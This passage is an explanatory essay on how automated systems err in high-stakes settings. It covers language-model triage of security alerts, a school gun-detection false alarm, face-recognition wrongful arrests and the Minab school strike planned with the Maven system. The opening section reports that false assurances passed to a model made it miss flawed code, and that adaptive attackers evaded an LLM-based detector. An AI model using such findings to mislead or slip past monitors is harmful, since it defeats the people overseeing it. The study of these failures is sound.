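When one tool uses another's output as evidence, their errors are no longer independent. Suppose an analyser wrongly marks 100 pieces of flawed code as safe and passes them to deepseek-chat. The model would miss 36 of them after these false assurances, compared with 25 at the rate it achieved with true notes. Someone who sees that both tools rated the code safe may treat the results as two independent findings, although the second is partly based on the first. To judge how much the second tool adds, a buyer needs to know how often it catches the first one's mistakes, which its overall accuracy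 does not show.

Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on one set of code but by only 8 points on new code, a gain that could have been chance. A better method was to have the model check each claim in a separate step and then show it which ones the code contradicted. In a test on 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy when given false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model gained 6 points, which was not statistically significant.

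Tsegai's results also favour separating the review from the original reasoning. When a model reviewed its own investigation in the same conversation, it did more harm than good. One such design corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. AIDA's final agent, which did not see the investigator's private reasoning, reversed 31 decisions, all correctly. Each involved a harmless alert that the investigator had wanted to escalate, so the review reduced false alarms but did not catch any attack that the investigator had dismissed.

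### Building a track record against an adversary

Attackers may change their methods to evade a new detector, whereas a tumour does not change its appearance when a hospital buys new software. This weakens the case for trusting an opaque security system on its track record. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks of 19 kinds and 10% of attacks of a twentieth. If all kinds are equally common, it catches 91% overall. An attacker who discovers the weakness has no reason to reproduce that mixture. He will use only the twentieth kind, and the detector will catch 10% of his attacks.

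In Canale's results, the system that found 61% of attacks found only 17% of those of types left out of its tuning. The language model also missed more attacks when the simulated attacker adapted to it. The fixed rules helped against this attacker because the model could not close an alert it never received. In the complete system, the adaptive attacker hid none of the seven attacks it targeted, but seven is a small number, and a real attacker would have more time to learn the rules.

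Defenders also often never learn whether they judged an alert correctly. Most cancers that screening misses eventually cause symptoms, so a hospital can count them, even if it has to wait two years. Ransomware also becomes obvious, but an intruder who quietly copies files may never be noticed. A centre can work out what share of its escalated alerts were real, but not how many attacks it missed. Missed attacks are even harder to find when software closes alerts by itself. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a product that closes reported emails it classifies as harmless, to save analysts time. The analysts therefore have no routine chance to discover its mistakes.

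Even when analysts record a verdict, it may not be independent evidence. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI assistant in a working operations centre, acknowledges that the analysts' judgments could not establish the assistant's accuracy because its reasoning had influenced them. The analysts also chose which alerts to show the assistant. The researchers suggest hiring other analysts to redo some of the cases.

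A centre could have people recheck a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the software's verdict, but it would need a large sample. If one closed alert in 10,000 were a real attack, a sample of 1,000 would have less than a 10% chance of including one. Staging attacks is more efficient because the defenders know the right answer, and unlike doctors, they can repeat a test as often as they like without harming anyone. But staged attacks cover only what the testers thought of, and success in a simulation may not carry over to a real network. Canale also ran his systems on 58 days of real login records from the US laboratory at Los Alamos, which included known activity by a team of testers posing as intruders. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, the systems found that activity only once.

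## Police acting on camera alerts and face matches

A network analyst who escalates a harmless alert usually just takes up a colleague's time, but when a school passes a false alert to the police, officers may arrive with guns drawn. This happened at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025, after trained staff had already reviewed the alert and correctly rejected it.

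### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches images from thousands of security cameras for guns. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the district's safety staff review each alert and either validate it and notify the police, or cancel it. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for information.

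That evening the software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been eating crisps with friends after football practice. The district's timeline shows how the alert and the cancellation came apart:

| Time | Event | Who knew the alert was false |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert | Nobody |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a school-safety facilitator with the county police review the alert and cancel it | The three reviewers, and anyone who read the cancellation |
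| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours | Not the principal, who had missed the cancellation |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon" | Still the reviewers, but apparently not the officers |

Allen told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, bent him over a police car and searched him. They found only the crisp packet.

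Someone working with the police had therefore helped cancel the alert 11 minutes before the principal reported it. The phrase "a suspicious person with a weapon" also left out the facts that might have made the officers more cautious: software had raised the alarm, the evidence was an object in a camera image, and reviewers had dismissed the alert.

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated the incident and reported in November 2025. The Banner reported that fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them from the police department. The principal had opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general noted that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed the cancellation only after trying to reach safety staff and then speaking to the police, who had by then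 cleared the school grounds. The review had reached the right answer in two minutes, but the principal still called for help afterwards.

That review mattered because the software's alerts rarely justify calling the police. The district had received thousands since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call. The share of alerts that showed an actual gun (the positive predictive value) may be even lower, since the figure counts calls to the police rather than guns. Anyone who treats an unreviewed alert as a gun sighting is making the base-rate mistake.

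### Explanations, changes and a lawsuit

The district and Omnilert both said the system had worked as intended. An Omnilert spokesman blamed the lighting, the colours of the packet and the way Allen held it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. The inspector general blamed the position and angle of Allen's hand. Police showed Allen the image, and he told The Banner that "it looked like a bag of chips". Omnilert declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge how understandable the error was.

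Allen is Black, and his grandfather suspects that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and does not consider race. But a system that ignores race can still make more mistakes about one group, for example if it handles dark skin badly in poor light. Checking for this would require comparing false-alarm rates across groups.

The district retrained its administrators and reminded school police officers of the after-hours procedure. The inspector general also recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and having staff use Omnilert's app, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. Using the app seems more promising than another reminder, since students in Skitka's flight-simulator study followed wrong directives just as often after she told them to verify each one. But an app for school staff does not help an officer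 who is already on the way. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's finding that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

On 17 November 2026, Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual officials, saying officers had handcuffed and searched all four of them. Their complaint, quoted in Griffith (2026), *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, accuses officials of having "unleashed this technology on their own students with no standards or protocols" against false alerts. It also alleges, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, that the company's own human reviewers, the first of two groups to check the alert, saw the image and wrongly passed it on.

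The students want damages and a court order barring the district from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Their lawyers also recommend that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system, which would address the step where the finding was lost. Eberhart (2026), in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*, treats the case as a test of whether vendors are accountable for their systems' mistakes. No court has ruled on the students' allegations.

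Omnilert also faces a claim that its system missed a real gun. A student wounded in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 alleges that the system failed to detect the gunman's pistol, WTVF reports. A school that made its system less sensitive to avoid another false alarm like Kenwood's would increase the risk of missing a gun. Evidence for balancing the two risks is hard to obtain. Maryland commissioned a study of weapon detection in its schools, with a final report due by 1 December 2026, but the law behind the study keeps the information collected out of the public record, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025).

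### How a face search produces suspects

Officers could disprove the Omnilert alert by searching a pocket, because it concerned an object. A false face match is harder to disprove because it points to a named person who resembles the suspect.

Police usually start with a picture from a security camera, called the probe image. The software converts the face into a numerical code, compares it with the codes of all the faces in a database, and ranks those faces by similarity. Databases often hold millions of photographs (King, *Expert Report of Dr. Michael C King*, 2024). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two kinds of search (*Face Recognition Vendor Test*, 2021). In an "identification" search, the software returns only faces whose similarity to the probe image exceeds a threshold. In an "investigation" search, the threshold is zero, so the software returns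 the most similar faces whether or not the person is in the database.

With a threshold, the expected number of false matches is roughly

false matches = number of faces in the database × false match rate

where the false match rate is the chance that two different people's faces exceed the threshold. Michigan's police database held 4 million mug shots and 41 million driving-licence and identity photographs when The Perpetual Line-Up, a 2016 study from Georgetown University, described it. For a search of 45 million photographs:

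| False match rate | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,500 | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 45 | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.45 | 36% |
| 1 in 45 billion | 0.001 | 0.1% |

A false match rate of one in a million would be excellent for unlocking a phone, but here it means 45 people are wrongly matched.

The best software does far better than that. NIST reports a false positive identification rate, which Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* defines as the share of searches for people who aren't in the database that still return someone above the threshold. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that in NIST's July 2024 results, software from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a setting where this rate was one in 1,000. The article's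 figure of 99.85% correct identification applies only to people who were in the database. To keep the rate at one in 1,000 when searching Michigan's 45 million photographs, the software would need the false match rate in the table's last row.

This accuracy doesn't carry over to police work, partly because of image quality. A dark or blurred probe image may not resemble even the right person's photograph closely enough to pass a strict threshold, so detectives have a reason to search without one. Suppose they run 1,000 such searches, the culprit is in the database half the time, and the software always ranks him first when he is. The first-ranked candidate is still innocent in the 500 searches where the culprit is absent. A bigger database makes this worse in one respect, because the closest wrong match will look more like the culprit.

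The second is that error rates differ between groups. In NIST tests published in 2019, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian faces and least common for Eastern European ones, and the rates differed by a factor of up to 100. At that extreme, a threshold that gives one false match in 1,000 searches for one group would give about one in ten for another. Many of the programs NIST tested are now obsolete, and the gap varied widely between programs, so a police force needs the figures for the version it uses.

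### The arrest of Robert Williams

On 2 October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The most detailed account of what followed is the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the University of Michigan filed for Robert Williams. It gives one side's version of a case that ended in a settlement, but much of it cites police documents and testimony. The police department also later called its own work "shoddy", according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024).

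The police did nothing for five months. In March 2019 a detective asked for a face search using a still from the shop's camera, in which a cap and shadow hid much of the thief's face. The Michigan State Police ran the search and named Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb, as an investigative lead. They wrote in capitals on the report that this was not a positive identification or probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. The report did not include a similarity score or the other candidates.

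It did contain one clue that the lead might be wrong. The matching photograph was from an expired driving licence. Michigan also had Williams's current licence photograph on file, but the search had not returned it as a likely match. A second detective took over in May. He evidently had the newer photograph, since he used it in a line-up, but he didn't ask the state police about the discrepancy.

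The detective tried to show the line-up to shop staff, one of whom had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds. He could not, so he showed it to a security consultant working for Shinola, who knew the thief only from the same video. Another detective told her that face recognition had already produced a match. With both detectives standing nearby, she compared six photographs with a still from the video and picked Williams.

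The detective requested an arrest warrant the same day. He wrote that face recognition "came back with a hit" and that the consultant had identified Williams, but he did not mention that she had never seen the thief in person. A sergeant who worked in timekeeping and had no investigative experience approved the request, and then a prosecutor and a magistrate did too. Neither the prosecutor nor the magistrate received the video, and the warning that the match was only a lead was lost along the way, much as the cancellation was at Kenwood.

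Police arrested Williams in January 2020 on his driveway, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When officers showed him the shop's picture, he held it beside his face, and they realised they had the wrong man. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks later. Nobody had asked him where he was at the time of the theft, when he was driving home from work outside Detroit.

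Tarrant (2023), a former assistant police chief, reviewed the records for Williams's lawyers in *Police Practices and Training Expert Report of Perry Tarrant*. He found that Detroit's police department gave new detectives no formal training in investigation or in using face recognition. The department reprimanded a captain and the detective who had requested the search, but Tarrant criticised it for not holding to account the detective who sought the warrant. That detective testified that he still considered his actions appropriate.

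### Why the line-up added almost nothing

The two pieces of evidence against Williams, a computer match and a consultant's identification, were not independent. The consultant had repeated the software's task with the same poor image, so whatever made Williams resemble the thief in that image could lead to the same error in both. She also knew there had been a match, which made automation bias more likely.

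A real eyewitness would have helped less than one might expect. How much a line-up adds depends on how much likelier a witness is to pick the suspect if he is guilty than if he is innocent:

odds after the line-up = odds before × (chance of a pick if guilty / chance of a pick if innocent)

When a witness picks a suspect from six photographs, the pick can be weaker evidence of guilt if police found the suspect through a face search. The search selects people because they look like the culprit, while the people in the other five photographs are chosen more loosely. Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 90% of the time. If police found an innocent suspect through something unrelated to his looks, such as a tip, a witness who always chooses someone might pick him one time in six, so a pick multiplies the odds of guilt by 5.4. If a face search found him and the witness would pick him 80% of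 the time, a pick raises the odds by only an eighth.

These percentages are invented, but the result also depends on how often leads are right before the line-up. James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time, estimated that the technology used by itself would misidentify people about 96% of the time. If 4% of leads were right, a witness picking the suspect would raise the chance of guilt to 18% in the ordinary line-up and 4.5% in the lookalike line-up. ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls the lookalike kind a "rigged lineup".

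An independent check has to use evidence other than the face. The detective could have asked Williams where he had been. Police had also linked a number plate to the thief through other shop thefts, and it had no connection to Williams.

A similar error occurred in New York, even though the witness had seen the offender in person rather than only on video. In April 2025, police there arrested Trevis Williams, who is not the Detroit man, after a woman reported that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. A face search of a grainy video had listed Williams among the possible matches, and the woman picked him from a photo line-up. She had described a man about eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter, and Williams's phone location data placed him miles away. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case in July. Again, only his face linked him to the crime, and the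 height difference alone should have stopped the investigation.

### Rules that call a match a lead

Detroit settled with Robert Williams in June 2024 and agreed to pay him $300,000, White (2024) reported. It also accepted rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. Several of them answer a particular mistake in his case:

| What happened to Williams | What Detroit now requires |
|---|---|
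| Police held a line-up on the strength of the match alone | Independent and reliable evidence must link a suspect to the crime before any line-up |
| A match and a line-up were the whole case for a warrant | The two together are never enough; a detective must document other evidence and get two supervisors' approval |
| The consultant knew about the match | Police may not tell witnesses that face recognition produced a lead |
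| Nobody followed up the missing newer photograph | The search form must record how many other photographs of the person the search failed to return |
| The prosecutor did not learn how weak the search was | If anyone faces charges, the prosecutor receives the form |

Police must also audit every case since 2017 in which they used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant, and tell prosecutors about any in which they had no other evidence.

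The older, more common rule is only that a match is a lead and not grounds for arrest. The ACLU of Maryland found that in most known wrongful arrests based on face recognition, police had received this warning and made the arrest anyway. The warning on its own is therefore a weak safeguard. The known cases don't show how often officers ignore it, because an arrest that breaks the rule but catches the right person is unlikely to attract attention.

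One weakness of a rule that a face match alone is not enough for an arrest is that a detective can appear to obey it by holding a line-up, which looks like a second piece of evidence. According to ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*, this step contributed to each of the known wrongful arrests from face matches in Detroit. There were three when the city settled, all of Black people. Detroit's new rule is better because it specifies what does not count as confirmation.

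Rules can also come too late or fail to reach the people who need to know them. In April 2019 Detroit's intelligence unit began requiring a second examiner to check each lead, but the requirement did not cover leads already issued, and detectives outside the unit were not required to know about it. By September the department had banned face searches for non-violent thefts, but it did not withdraw the warrant for Williams, and officers arrested him under it almost four months later.

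### The police case for the technology

The best argument for face recognition is that detectives often have no other lead. The Shinola investigation had made no progress for five months before the search. New York's police commissioner reported in 2019 that his detectives had requested 7,024 face searches in 2018, which produced possible matches in 1,851 cases and led to 998 arrests. If most of those arrests were sound, the technology helped solve hundreds of crimes. But the figures do not show how many arrests led to convictions, or how many of the suspects detectives would have found anyway.

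The figures for live face recognition are stronger. London's Metropolitan Police uses cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. In the year to September 2025 it scanned more than three million faces, made 962 arrests and, by its own count, had ten false alerts. If the watchlist held 10,000 people, that would be about 30 billion comparisons, or one false match in three billion. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. Ten alerts are too few to measure a difference between groups, but this split is enough to justify looking for one.

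London's results don't justify the kind of search that led police to Williams. London's watchlist is thousands of times smaller than Michigan's database, its cameras take better pictures, and its software only flags matches above a threshold. Officers there can also stop the person and check an identity document within minutes, so most errors delay an innocent person only briefly, whereas Williams spent a night in a cell before anyone compared him with the picture.

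There is much less public evidence that gun detection helps. Baltimore County officials say they have examples of Omnilert helping to prevent bad outcomes, but in their joint statement after the Kenwood incident they don't describe any or say how many there are. The district has since had another false alarm, at Parkville High School, where police searched the building and found no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database.

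## The missile strike on a school in Minab

People who plan a missile strike have to find any mistake before the missile hits, whereas police who act on a false alert can still catch the error by searching a pocket or comparing a face with a photograph. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that the school was fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. US forces were planning strikes with the Maven Smart System, decision-support software that combines intelligence and suggests targets. The public evidence suggests that the error began with an old database entry, but accounts of Maven's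 part in it conflict.

No count of the dead is final. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives two detailed counts, one from Minab's prosecutor and one from independent investigators. According to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press (AP) report in Gulf News, a UN fact-finding mission attributed 178 deaths, 22 of them in Lamerd, to two US strikes that day. *Old intelligence and AI?* (The Independent, 2026) cites a higher figure from Iran's ambassador to the UN, and *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (Cohen, CNN) also gives a higher figure.

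| Who gave the count | Killed at the school |
|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156, including 120 schoolchildren |
| Independent investigators | 157, including 123 children |
| UN mission | At least 156 (178 minus the 22 at Lamerd) |
| Iranian state media, according to AP | 168, most of them children |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media, according to CNN | 182 (168 children and 14 adults) |

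AP and CNN attribute different figures to the same Iranian media, and one of them may have confused the total with the number of children. The two lowest counts are the most detailed, and the UN mission's figure is consistent with them. The best-supported estimate is therefore about 156 dead, at least 120 of them children.

The United States has come close to acknowledging the strike, but by mid-September President Donald Trump's administration had neither directly accepted responsibility nor published the Pentagon's findings. Trump at first tried to blame Iran, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. By 11 March a preliminary military assessment had found the US at fault, an unnamed official said in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). In May Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which runs US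 military operations in the Middle East, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Trump later told Fox News that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible, but added, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

### How Maven shortens the path to a strike

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to have software search drone footage for militants' hideouts. The technology company Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which handles many more kinds of data. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, and Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describe how it works:

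1. Maven gathers radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other intelligence, and combines them into one picture of the battlefield.
2. It suggests possible targets. An officer can ask for a list of, say, missile batteries or communications sites, ranked by strategic importance.
3. For a chosen target, it identifies the unit best placed to strike and proposes a direction of attack, weapons and fuel.
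4. A commander approves the plan on the same screen.
5. After the strike, Maven reviews damage reports and produces new target lists within minutes.

Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Albergotti reports that Maven cuts hours or days of planning to minutes.

Since late 2024 Maven has also used Anthropic's language model Claude, though descriptions of its role differ. Albergotti describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives a similar number for targets struck rather than suggested, reporting that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours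 with Maven's help. A strike can count as "helped" by Maven even if people had chosen the target years before and used the software only to assign a missile to it. No public record separates such strikes from those on targets the software suggested.

A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

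### How a school stayed on the target list

The UN mission concluded that the school building was the missile's intended point of impact, so the mistake was choosing the building as a target.

The school building had once been part of the IRGC base. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite images analysed by Amnesty International. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes an image from 1 December 2025, three months before the strike, that shows people in front of the school and paintwork that had changed since September 2024. Anyone who checked that image to see whether the building was still part of the base could have seen that it was not.

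US military records still classified the school as an IRGC facility. The Decoder, summarising an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, much as the cancellation at Kenwood High School did not reach the principal. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The imagery they used was seven years old, according to the New York Times.

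The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in changes. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The Pentagon is replacing MIDB with an automated system called MARS, but the project is years late, and in 2020 Congress's audit office had already reported long-standing deficiencies.

The military calls a fixed site like the Minab base a deliberate target, meaning that planners select it in advance. In Albergotti's account of the usual procedure, Central Command keeps a list of targets compiled over decades, which military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. They can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail, but they have no reason to ask unless something seems odd.

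There is also an optional procedure called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is still unclear whether Central Command carried out the vetting.

Cohen reports that CNN's sources describe a more serious failure, in which senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence about possible targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

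| Step in the error | Evidence | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| The school was separate from the base and in use | Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International | Documented |
| US records still listed it as military | Preliminary US assessment, which several outlets describe | Reported from unnamed officials |
| An analyst's 2019 note never reached the target database | Los Angeles Times, in The Decoder's summary | Reported from an unpublished investigation |
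| Reviewers used seven-year-old images | New York Times, in the same summary | Reported from an unpublished investigation |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | CNN's sources, in Cohen's report | Reported from unnamed sources |
| Central Command skipped the optional vetting | None either way | Unknown |
| Forces struck more than 1,000 targets in a day | O'Connor and other press reports | Widely reported |
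| AI put the school on the list | Conflicting accounts in Klare and Albergotti | Disputed |

Most of the table relies on anonymous sources who were not supposed to discuss the inquiry. Their accounts are consistent with each other and with the satellite images, which makes the old entry a credible cause. The report that warnings were bypassed matters most for assigning blame, but it is harder to check because no public image or document supports it.

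### Why more reviewers would not have caught it

The entry for the building was accurate when somebody wrote it. It became wrong because the site changed and the record did not. If a share *r* of listed sites changes use each year, and nobody updates the entries, then

chance that an entry is out of date after *t* years = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*

Suppose one site in 200 changes use each year. After seven years without updates, about 34 entries in a list of 1,000 would be out of date. Even if software correctly ranked all 1,000 by the importance of what the entries describe, some of the highest-ranked targets might be schools, warehouses or empty buildings.

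An officer who checks the list by reading the same entries will approve all 34, because each describes a military site and comes with coordinates and an old photograph that match the description. Additional reviewers who read the same entries would approve them too. As with the police line-up, an approval is evidence that a target is military only if it is more likely when the target is military than when it is not. A reviewer who has only the stale record is equally likely to approve the target in either case, so her approval adds nothing. A photograph taken last month would make her check independent of that record. She might then reject 80% of the out-of-date entries while approving nearly all the correct ones. Her approval would multiply the odds that a target is military by about five, and only seven of the 34 would remain on the list.

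Repeated reviews can do harm because they make an entry look better tested than it is. Repeated checks also failed without any AI in 1999, when US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The databases that officials used to validate the target did not contain the embassy's correct location, so checking one against another did not expose the error. According to TRT World, George Tenet, then director of the CIA, later told Congress that database maintenance was "one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort" but had suffered because staff were spread thin.

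Lack of time is a weaker excuse than the pace of the war suggests. If comparing a target with a recent image took ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, which 25 analysts could do in a seven-hour shift. Planners can also check buildings before a war starts, because buildings don't move, and they can begin with the oldest entries. They could have identified those entries from the warnings that CNN's sources describe. Time is a real constraint for targets that appear during the fighting, such as a mobile missile launcher, because planners may lose the target while they wait for better evidence.

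A shortage of qualified analysts may be a harder problem than a shortage of time. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the founding director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career while the military focused on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He still saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

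### Competing accounts of AI's part

Albergotti reported in March that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts, not AI. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the satellite images or an internet search would have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

The argument shows that better use of software could have prevented the strike, but it provides little evidence of what Maven did. Software might also have misread the images. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in poor conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures don't settle the question, because they are old and spotting a new wall by comparing two images is a different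 task from identifying a vehicle.

Klare, by contrast, reports that, according to a preliminary assessment by Central Command, the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But he also calls AI's role unclear and quotes officials who told the New York Times that the cause was probably "human error in wartime". His account may be compatible with the previous one if Maven compiled its list partly from the old database.

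Bloomberg reported in September that an unreleased Pentagon review cited overreliance on AI. That could mean that planners accepted Maven's suggestions without opening the underlying records, or that they assumed the software had already verified those records, which it was not designed to do. Either would be automation bias, but the remedies differ, and outsiders can't tell which the reviewers meant.

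The Pentagon says that Maven does not independently select or remove targets and that human commanders decide on every strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which draws on other reporting by Bloomberg. This may well be true, but it does not show that the commanders had any information the software lacked.

The strike might have happened even without Maven. The base had probably been on a target list for years, and any large campaign would likely have included it early. No public evidence shows that software misidentified the school. The stronger argument against AI is that it let commanders order more strikes in a day, which left less attention for each and may have made warnings about old data seem like an obstacle. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that such systems mainly serve to generate as many valuable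 targets as possible. Speed is therefore a plausible contributor, but nobody has published how long anyone spent reviewing the Minab target.

### Evidence from Somalia and Gaza

Albergotti suggests that automated targeting, like self-driving cars, may turn out to be safer overall despite some terrible accidents. The limited evidence from Maven's early use does not support this. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the civilian casualty monitor Airwars, Shabibi (2026) reports that civilian harm increased after US forces introduced Maven in Somalia in December 2017, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it.

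The timing alone does not show that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that used Maven remains classified, so Shabibi cannot compare strikes with and without it. Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia earlier in 2017, and the US carried out more of them in the following years. More strikes under looser rules could have harmed more civilians with or without AI. The analysis is better evidence against the claim that AI had already made strikes safer than for the claim that AI made them more dangerous.

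Shabibi also describes a case from Syria that shows a different kind of error. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two farm workers died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were going home from an olive press. If so, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but that detection could not establish who was inside. Computer-security analysts would call this a benign trigger. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

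In Gaza, by contrast, software reportedly helped decide which people were fighters. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972 in April 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His main sources were six Israeli intelligence officers. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was male, although they knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Confirming that a target was male would have caught almost none of these errors, because it could not distinguish a militant from any other man.

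The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders have no records to test either account. If the officers are right, Lavender produced many of the errors, whereas the known error at Minab came from people who failed to update a record.

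### What the law asks of a commander

Under the law of war, attackers must distinguish military targets from civilian ones. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Under a 2023 revision of the Pentagon's law of war manual, commanders are to presume that a building is civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise.

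Lawyers judge a commander by the information reasonably available at the time. A commander who relied in good faith on an entry that several reviews had confirmed could argue that she had done what was feasible. That defence is much weaker if she had been warned that the entry was years out of date and approved the strike anyway to save time. The claims of CNN's anonymous sources therefore matter more legally than the dispute about AI.

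Under the separate doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. An honest mistake is not a crime, so the doctrine may not apply at Minab. But a commander cannot rely on the strike having been an honest mistake without finding out what happened, which is one reason the state of the US inquiry matters.

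Philosophers have argued that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed for a machine's decision. Minab does not clearly fit that argument, because several groups had duties they may have neglected. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees the database and its delayed replacement, analysts reviewed the site, and commanders approved the strike. So far, it has been difficult to get any of them to explain what they did.

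### The UN finding

The UN mission is a panel of independent experts that the Human Rights Council created in 2022. In September 2026, it reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks that killed or injured civilians. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, summarises the mission's view of the school strike as a reckless failure of target verification.

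The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran explained in an earlier report that "reasonable grounds to believe" is the usual standard for UN investigations. It is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court requires. The mission's findings do not bind any government, though prosecutors could use them later. The White House and the State Department both rejected the findings. The State Department said it gave them no credibility and pointed out that the US had withdrawn from the council.

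Rona thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. One difficulty is that an indiscriminate attack is normally one that isn't aimed at a specific military target, such as the shelling of a whole town. The missile at Minab was aimed precisely at one building, which its planners apparently believed was military. The mission therefore has to argue that firing without proper verification can be reckless enough to count as indiscriminate. That depends on what the planners knew, which nobody in a position to say has disclosed publicly. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

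### The US inquiry

After a strike, the US military normally assesses the damage in three stages. In the first two, analysts determine whether the missile hit its intended target and what damage it did. Cohen reports that analysts finished both stages within a week of the Minab strike, and that their findings indicated the US was responsible. In the third stage, the DIA usually examines all the relevant intelligence, but as of early July nobody had ordered that stage.

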